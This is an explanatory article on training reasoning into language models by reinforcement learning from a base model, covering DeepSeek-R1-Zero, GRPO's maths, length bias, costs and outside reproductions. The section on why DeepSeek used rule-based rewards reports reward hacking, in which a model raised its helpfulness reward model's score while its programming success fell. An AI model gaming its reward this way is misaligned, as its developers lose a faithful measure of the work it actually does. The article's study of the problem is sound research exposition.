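# Reinforcement learning from a base model without human demonstrations: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successors

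## What does it mean to learn reasoning without human demonstrations?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. Before it answers a problem in mathematics or programming, it works through the problem in text, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Earlier models did this too, mostly because people had shown them how. DeepSeek took a model that had only been trained to predict text, gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones, without showing it any worked solutions at this stage. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, published in September 2025 alongside the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*, called this the company's major innovation.

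The result bears on an old dispute in AI research about whether a system does better when people build their knowledge into it or when it learns for itself using large amounts of computation. How relevant the result is depends on what each stage of training contributes.

### The stages of training, on one problem

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems. One problem is to work out how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The answer is 6.

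Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. If a web page contains "96 cookies among 16 people makes 6 each", pretraining raises the probability of "6" after "makes".

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Given Beth's problem, a base model might work out the answer or add another question about Beth's cookies, since both continuations occur in the kind of text it learned from. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the general point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks.

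A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model writes on the way to an answer. In Beth's problem, the trace is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion weights to give only the answer instead of the full solution, its success rate on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) offers one reason why the steps help: a model that writes them out can use more computation on problems that need more steps. The paper also found that large enough models produce such traces when given only a few worked examples in the prompt.

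Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model copies example responses. Someone writes out the three steps above, and the training raises the probability of each token in them, given Beth's problem. Cobbe and colleagues used the same next-token objective for this as for pretraining, but on different text.

Reinforcement learning gives the model nothing to copy. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring text more likely. Suppose four attempts at Beth's problem end in 6, 8, 6 and 96. The two that end in 6 score 1 and the others score 0, so the update favours whatever steps led to 6. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes the objective as

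$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $x$ is a problem from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its weights $\theta$, $y$ is the text that the model generates, and $r$ is the score. In words: find the weights that give the highest average score.

The reward $r$ is verifiable when it comes from an automatic check. For Beth, a short program compares the last number with 6; for a programming task, it runs the code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. The check replaces a reward model, which is a second neural network that estimates what human judges would prefer. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls such feedback weak but scalable compared with the richer labels of supervised fine-tuning. The check gives one number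 for a whole attempt, while a written solution gives a target for every token, but a computer can run the check millions of times.

Beth's problem also shows a weakness of the check. An attempt that adds the four batches to the two dozen gets 4 + 2 = 6 and earns the same reward as the correct solution. Cobbe and colleagues found false positives of this kind when they labelled solutions by their final answers.

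*Hybrid-LoRA* notes that a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In zero RL, developers skip the fine-tuning on reasoning traces and start reinforcement learning directly from the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

### How models learned to reason before 2025

Most earlier methods relied on human work, but the kind of work differed. For GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems that a bright middle-school student can solve, human workers wrote both the problems and the solutions, and were told to explain their work as fully as they could. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that with plain fine-tuning, even the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3, the largest, would probably need at least a hundred times more training data to solve 80% of the test problems. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so that would mean at least 750,000 handwritten solutions.

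Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using both human-written responses and human rankings. A team of 40 contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked alternative model outputs for a further 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to earn higher scores from the reward model. The aim was general helpfulness rather than mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning became the standard sequence.

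In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of machine-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of many candidate solutions to each problem in a 500-problem sample from MATH, a benchmark much harder than GSM8K. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time, clearly beating a reward model trained on final answers alone. The human labelling was the expensive part, because a computer can check a final answer in MATH but, as Lightman and colleagues wrote, there is no simple way to automate the checking of steps.

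*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) already needed very little human writing. The researchers put around ten worked examples in the prompt and had a model attempt thousands of problems. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the loop with the improved model. They showed that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On a test of common-sense questions, their model, with 6 billion weights, scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. But the loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, because failed attempts gave it nothing to train on. To fix this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and had it work backwards to a justification.

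DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) raises two objections to training on human reasoning. One is that it does not scale, because people have to annotate the traces. The figures above support this for large handwritten collections, but less so for a method like STaR, which needed only a handful of examples.

The other complaint is that copying people limits the model to the level of the people it copies and shuts out routes to an answer that no human would take. DeepSeek's researchers add that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking. The GSM8K solution to the problem about Beth, for example, stops at 6 without checking that 16 × 6 = 96. The complaint applies most directly to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It applies less to rankings and step labels, since a labeller may recognise a better solution than she would have written. When DeepSeek decided to skip SFT, it had only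 what the paper calls a hypothesis that human-defined patterns "may limit model exploration".

### The bitter lesson and the precedent in Go

Both complaints apply an already well-known argument to language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on seventy years of AI research, Rich Sutton (2019) concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He reasoned that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. Under that assumption, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. The assumption fails over a period slightly longer than a typical project, because far more computation becomes available.

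Sutton bases the lesson on four historical observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and building in knowledge even holds back progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning, the two methods he thinks can grow without limit. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wants systems that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

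Language models are hard to place in this scheme. In speech recognition, the winning methods learned from huge training sets, and Sutton counts them as relying less on human knowledge than the methods they replaced. By that standard, pretraining is general learning at scale, but the web text used for it is also a record of what people have discovered. The 2019 essay does not address this case, though Sutton has since taken a position on it.

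Go, one of his own examples, is a much cleaner comparison. To build the AlphaGo program that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, DeepMind first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started with random weights, so its first moves were random. For each move, it searched ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the results of the search and the winner of the game. The improved network made later searches stronger, and this cycle continued over 4.9 million games against itself.

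After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of the original match, and won 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat a stronger program, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. The match with Master is more informative about learning without human demonstrations, because Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. Master also used handcrafted features of the board, so the match does not entirely isolate the effect of those games.

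Another comparison by Silver and colleagues bears directly on the idea of a cap. They trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, only to predict expert moves from human games. It was the better player at first, and it remained better at predicting human professionals' moves. But AlphaGo Zero overtook it as a player within 24 hours and ended up far stronger, which showed that predicting expert moves and playing well are different skills. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later favored variations that had been unknown. It learned "ladders", capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons, only late in training.

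Some human knowledge remained even here, though little for a game that people have studied for thousands of years. The researchers listed the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that the game is unchanged under rotation and reflection.

### Three questions inside the word "zero"

The name DeepSeek-R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, while R1-Zero began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. "Zero" could mean no human examples in the training, no human habits in the result, or no human data anywhere. Which meaning is used makes little difference for AlphaGo Zero, but a language model can meet some of these conditions and not others. It could train without handwritten solutions and still reason in an entirely human manner, or it could need human text to get started and later arrive at methods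 that no person ever wrote down.

R1-Zero's training used no human reasoning traces after pretraining, but the pretraining data did include them. DeepSeek's researchers state that this data held a great deal of mathematics and code, and that the base model had therefore seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers that OpenAI's models had generated.

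Whether the resulting reasoning is free of human priors is a question about the model's behaviour. A human prior is a tendency that comes from human-written text or human design choices. *DeepSeek-R1* says the method lets the model explore reasoning patterns "independent of human priors". The same paper credits the base model's exposure to reasoning traces with its ability to generate plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning can then select from. These two claims are hard to reconcile without qualification. Suppose the trained model reaches the answer 6 and then checks that 16 × 6 = 96. It may have learned through trial and error that checking leads to more reward, or the base model may already have picked up the habit from people who check their sums online, and the reward only made it more frequent. The training method is the same in both cases, so they can be told apart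 only by examining the base model closely.

R1-Zero does not test whether a model could learn to reason this way with no pretraining on human text. Go is a poor guide to this question because even two random players produce a winner, so the first games contain something to learn from. A language model with random weights produces random strings. Practically none of them would present 6 as the answer to Beth's problem, so practically every attempt would score zero and there would be nothing to reinforce. Zelikman and colleagues faced a milder form of this difficulty, and chose their base model partly because it was large enough to generate solutions worth learning from. Some source of half-decent first attempts therefore seems necessary in practice, but this does not show that the source has to be human writing, or that the writing has to contain worked reasoning.

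## How was DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained, and how well did it do?

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. Most of these weights sit in separate sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so about 37 billion weights are active for each token. DeepSeek then turned this model into R1-Zero with 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. In each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, a program scored the 512 answers, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) adjusted the weights. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers in total.

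### From a question to a score

R1-Zero trained on questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, which DeepSeek's researchers describe in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, and each had a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. The researchers left out proofs because their correctness is hard to check. The programming problems came with tests that the code had to pass, and the science questions were multiple choice. It is unclear from DeepSeek's published figures how many different questions R1-Zero trained on.

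A base model continues text, so it won't necessarily follow a question with an answer. DeepSeek therefore placed each question in a short template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template, the assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own pair of tags. The prompt ends after the question, where the assistant's reply would begin, so the model is likely to continue with an attempted solution.

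The researchers limited the template to this structure, with no instructions to check work or use a particular strategy, because they wanted to see what training would produce without them. The template still matters a lot. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 questions from the MATH benchmark. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of these models to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. It answered more often with DeepSeek's template.

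The model then writes 16 answers to the question. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so the answers differ. Some may use a different method, and others may make arithmetic mistakes.

Each answer earns a reward based on two rules. The accuracy rule provides a verifiable reward. For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its final answer in a specified place, such as inside a box, so that a program can compare it with the known answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The format rule checks that the reasoning is between the right tags. Neither rule depends on what the reasoning contains.

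### Scoring each answer against its group

A reward of 1 means more on some questions than on others. If the model almost always solves a problem, one more correct answer is no reason to change much. If it almost always fails, a correct answer is rare and worth reinforcing. GRPO takes this into account by comparing each answer with the others in its group. The result is the advantage, a number that sets the direction and size of the update:

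$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\{r_1, \dots, r_G\})}{\text{std}(\{r_1, \dots, r_G\})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $G$ is the number of answers in the group, which was 16 for R1-Zero. The numerator is the answer's reward minus the group's average. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary.

If 2 of the 16 answers are right, then ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. Training therefore makes the two right answers considerably more likely and each of the fourteen wrong ones slightly less likely. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

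The same calculation for other groups of 16 gives the following values:

| Right answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 14 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all 16 answers fail, each one's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all 16 succeed. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

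The format reward complicates this slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* lists format as a separate reward, and *EFRame* (2025) points out that such side rewards dominate the advantage when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. For example, if all 16 answers are wrong but 12 use the tags correctly, and correct tags earn 1 point, those 12 get an advantage of about +0.58, and training makes them more likely. This should matter less once the model uses the tags every time, because every answer in the group then gets the same format reward.

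### The GRPO objective

The advantages feed into the quantity that the training tries to maximise. DeepSeek's researchers define it in *DeepSeek-R1* as follows, with $\rho_i$ added here as shorthand for a ratio that they write out in full:

$$\mathcal{J}_{GRPO}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

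$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i \mid q)}, \qquad \mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions $q$ from the training collection and over the groups of answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ that the model samples for them.
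- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model with these weights gives answer $o_i$ to question $q$.
- $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answers.
- $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the new probability of an answer to its old probability. A value of 1.1 means that the answer has become 10% more likely since the model wrote it.
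- $A_i$ is the advantage.
- $\varepsilon$ is the clipping range, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the model.
- $\pi_{ref}$ is a reference model, $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$ estimates how far the current model has moved away from it, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts.

Without the clipping and the KL term, the objective would be the average of $\rho_i A_i$. This average increases when answers with a positive advantage become more likely or answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

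Clipping matters because the model changes while it is still learning from old answers, and with each change those answers become less informative about what it would write now. DeepSeek also used this method to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. According to the *Nature* supplement, that model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, which the researchers split into 16 batches of 512. By the last batch, the weights had already changed 15 times.

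Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Once a right answer is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it, making it even more likely no longer increases the objective. For a wrong answer, the objective stops increasing once the answer's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. The minimum in the formula keeps clipping from weakening the correction when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, for example by making a right answer less likely.

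The KL penalty is zero when the current model and the reference model give an answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. In the Qwen run, $\beta$ was only 0.001. The researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point. They explain that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that they wanted to allow exploration while keeping training stable. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out. It usually serves to keep a model close to the kind of text on which a neural reward model is accurate, but a rule that compares answers is not limited to such text.

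GRPO is a simplified version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was already the common choice for reinforcement learning on language models. Both use a clipped ratio, but PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The final reward is also hard to predict from a partial answer, because the model may later revise its reasoning and contradict what it wrote earlier.

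This saves money, but there is little evidence that it improves reasoning. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH using a model with 16 billion weights, 2.4 billion of them active. With a common default setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. After the researchers tuned that setting, PPO nearly matched GRPO.

### Why DeepSeek used rules instead of a neural reward model

DeepSeek scored answers with rules, which limited training to problems with checkable answers. A neural reward model can also score essays and proofs, so using one would have allowed much more training material. DeepSeek avoided one mainly because of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. A neural reward model only estimates quality, so over millions of attempts some answers will score well by mistake, and reinforcement learning will make those answers more common.

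DeepSeek saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness. Over several hundred training steps, the reward rose while the model's success rate on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces fell. Retraining the reward model can correct such flaws, but the researchers note that this takes more computation and complicates training.

The DeepSeek team also tried reward models that score individual steps, like the one Lightman and colleagues built from human labels. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step is correct. In large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefits of these models did not justify the extra computation.

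DeepSeek's researchers also tried and failed to use a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, applied to pieces of reasoning instead of Go moves. Text branches into far more possible continuations than a board game does, and when they limited how far the search could extend from each point, the model could get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The search also needed a value model to guide it, which they found hard to train. R1-Zero therefore lacks the part of AlphaGo Zero that supplied better moves to learn from, and can learn only from the best of its own 16 attempts.

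Rules have flaws too, since they accept a right answer with wrong reasoning, but a rule that compares two numbers lacks the many hidden weak spots of a neural network. In the *Nature* supplement, the researchers report that a language model also resists reward hacking well if it only has to compare a short answer with a known correct one.

### What the run cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours (just over eight days), or roughly 101,000 chip-hours in total. It puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. That is less than four cents for each answer the model generated during training.

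That price explains much of the method's appeal over paying people to write solutions. Building R1-Zero from scratch would cost more, because DeepSeek's cost table omits the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base and the researchers' earlier experiments on a smaller model to test whether the method worked.

DeepSeek at first limited each response to 32,768 tokens. If a response reached this limit before giving a final answer, the accuracy rule had nothing to check. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

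### How well it did

DeepSeek mainly tested R1-Zero on problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high school students. During reinforcement learning, the share of problems the model solved on an average attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%.

The January 2025 version of the paper gave R1-Zero a lower final score of 71.0%. That was slightly behind OpenAI's o1-0912, an early version of the company's first reasoning model, which scored 74.4% in the same comparison. The later score puts R1-Zero slightly ahead of o1-0912.

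R1-Zero reached 86.7% with majority voting, in which the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem and graded only the most common one. Voting helps if a model's wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers while its right answers all agree. It takes 64 times as much computation per problem as sampling a single answer.

The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek built this model from the same base model, but gave it the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The scores in the *Nature* supplement show where R1-Zero gained and where it did not:

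| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
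| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

R1-Zero did much better on hard problems with short, definite answers, the kind its training rewarded. It did far worse at following format instructions, and on IF-Eval it scored below its own base model's 58.6%. Training rewarded only one kind of formatting, putting the reasoning between the right tags, so R1-Zero had no incentive to get better at following other instructions or even to keep the ability it started with.

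R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the gap between them on AIME. The gap shows that training on verifiable rewards alone can beat one conventional training recipe on mathematics. But it does not show how much of the gain comes from leaving out supervised fine-tuning, because the models differ in other ways. R1-Zero writes very long solutions, while DeepSeek-V3 is what DeepSeek calls a non-reasoning model, a type that generates far less text before answering. The two also went through different amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning.

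The test problems may also have leaked into the pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from text written up to July 2024, and AIME 2024 took place early that year. The researchers removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million documents in mathematics alone. They acknowledge that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. CNMO 2024 is a better test because it took place after July 2024, and R1-Zero's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is larger there than on AIME. Leakage is therefore unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

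The model improved most on the hardest level of problems in MATH, where its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90% during training. On the easier problems, its accuracy soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

### Longer answers and the length bias

As R1-Zero's accuracy rose, the average length of its answers to the training questions also increased throughout the run, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek's researchers present this as one of their main findings. They argue that the model learned to spend more computation on harder problems, and they describe the growth as "an intrinsic development within the model", not the result of outside adjustments. The much-discussed "aha moment", in which the model stopped to reconsider its approach, accompanied this growth.

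Reinforcement learning may lengthen answers because a longer answer leaves room to check a result or try a second method. If answers that do this are right more often, they earn more reward and become more common. But at least one outside adjustment also affected length, as answers abruptly became longer when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200.

Liu and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for part of the growth. They argue that GRPO itself favours long answers when those answers are wrong. Their version of the objective, without the KL term, spells out how the algorithm treats individual tokens:

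$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{m_{i,1}+m_{i,2}+\dots+m_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|}, \qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $m_{i,t}$ is the contribution of its $t$-th token, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is that token's probability ratio. The problem is the factor $1/|o_i|$, which divides an answer's advantage evenly among its tokens.

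In the group with 2 right answers out of 16, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, which is divided by the answer's length in tokens. Each token therefore gets a push of about −0.00076 in a 500-token wrong answer, but only −0.000076 in a 5,000-token one. Because training discourages the tokens of long wrong answers less, the model's wrong answers get longer over many steps.

For right answers, the effect is reversed. An advantage of +2.65 gives each token a push of 0.0053 in a 500-token answer but only 0.00053 in a 5,000-token one, so the formula favours short right answers. Whether the average answer gets longer depends on which effect is stronger. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports the same bias and attributes much of it to wrong answers. In its experiments with a related training method, a model that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than one that learned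 only from right answers.

Liu and colleagues also criticise dividing by the standard deviation. This multiplies the differences from the mean by about 3 in a group with 2 right answers, but only by 2 in a group with 8. GRPO therefore gives more weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model than simply maximising the average reward would. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that such questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rarer outcome. In the table above, the two right answers get +2.65 and the fourteen wrong ones −0.38, compared with +1 and −1 in an evenly split group.

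Liu and colleagues propose a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It drops the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. It also replaces $1/|o_i|$ with the same constant for all answers, such as one divided by the maximum length. In the example, right answers then get an advantage of +0.875 and wrong ones get −0.125, and the weight of each token no longer depends on the answer's length.

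This takes GRPO back to the idea behind REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a method from before R1-Zero that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. For a right answer in the example, only 1 of the other 15 is right, so the result is 1 − 1/15 ≈ 0.933. This is 16/15 times Dr. GRPO's 0.875, and that factor is the same for every answer in a group of 16.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH problems with both algorithms. They used DeepSeek's template and rewarded only correct final answers. With both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward increased, but with GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was hardly improving. Dr. GRPO kept the length under control and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without a loss of accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes, the comparison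 does not show how much each contributed, although only the division by length directly affects the length of answers.

When a small Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics was trained with GRPO, its accuracy and the length of its answers rose together, as they had in R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO largely removed the growth in length, which suggests that the longer answers were not mainly a result of the model learning to reason at length.

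Other researchers also saw answers grow longer when they trained with PPO instead of GRPO, but this is not independent evidence that longer answers result only from better reasoning. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by the length of the answer, as GRPO does, even though PPO's formula does not. Two of the five came from attempts to reproduce R1-Zero.

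The bias matters less for conclusions about accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares what models learn from right answers with what they learn from wrong ones. Repeating the experiment with the corrected algorithm produced the same trends in performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) presents Dr. GRPO as one of the standard fixes for GRPO.

It is unknown how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length the bias explains. Liu and colleagues give no figure, and their controlled experiments used models hundreds of times smaller. In those experiments, answers still grew longer after the correction while the reward was rising, so the bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may have played no part in R1-Zero. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* contains the division by the standard deviation, but it treats each answer as a whole and has no factor of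 $1/|o_i|$. If the training code followed that equation exactly, long wrong answers were penalized as much as short ones. If it followed the token-by-token version that Liu and colleagues analyse, some of the growth came from wrong answers that got longer without getting better.

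## Has the result been reproduced on other models and at larger scale?

Several groups outside DeepSeek have reproduced the result for mathematics. They applied zero RL to base models with half a billion to a trillion weights, and nearly all of these models became better at solving mathematics problems. The gains varied enormously, however, and some groups had to change the recipe before it worked well.

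*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO on Qwen2.5, a family of base models from Alibaba. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, presented a modified version of GRPO. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried one simple recipe on ten base models. The largest run so far is in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group and Renmin University, which trained a model with a trillion weights. Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B-RL-Zero from its own base model, and *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) later tested MiMo-7B-RL-Zero along with many other released models.

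The table gives scores in percent before and after training. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Base model | Weights | Algorithm | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | PPO | – → 48.1 | 10.8 → 91.4 | Hu and colleagues (AIME), Kou and colleagues (MATH) |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | GRPO variant | near 0 → 50 | – | *DAPO* |
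| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | GRPO | 4.5 → 27.2 | 68.6 → 82.4 | Zeng and colleagues |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Mistral-Small-24B | 24 billion | GRPO | 0.5 → 13.1 | 43.6 → 70.6 | Zeng and colleagues |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | GRPO | 0.2 → 0.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | Zeng and colleagues |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 7 billion | – | – | 65.8 → 76.4 | Kou and colleagues |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first RL stage | Ling-2.5-1T-Base | 1 trillion | GRPO variant | – → 89.1 | – | Tang and colleagues |

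The scores after training are easier to compare than the gains, because the starting scores depend on how the base model was tested. The table gives two very different starting scores for Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500. Kou and colleagues got 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt template, under which the base model does badly, while Zeng and colleagues got 68.6% with a different prompt and sampling method. Part of the rise from 10.8% to 91.4% therefore comes from learning to respond to a particular template rather than learning mathematics.

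Across 18 zero-RL runs on Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 base models, Kou and colleagues found a median gain of 42.9 percentage points on MATH-500. The same caution applies to this figure. In one of the runs, their own GRPO training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, from 16.9% to 76.0%, but Zeng and colleagues had measured the same base model at 63.6%. The model improved under either measurement, but the gain could be about 59 points or about 12.

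### Three runs from the same base model

Qwen2.5-32B became the usual test of whether outsiders could match DeepSeek, because DeepSeek had trained it too and reported 47.0% on AIME 2024. The first attempt by the ByteDance team fell well short. With plain GRPO, their model reached only 30%, and they suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. They then added five changes one after another:

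| Training recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + leave out answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| + replace questions with all-right or all-wrong groups | 50% |

Two of the changes deal with answers cut off at the token limit. Plain GRPO scored these as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to the cutoff. The team first excluded them from the update, then added a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 of the 20,480 tokens allowed.

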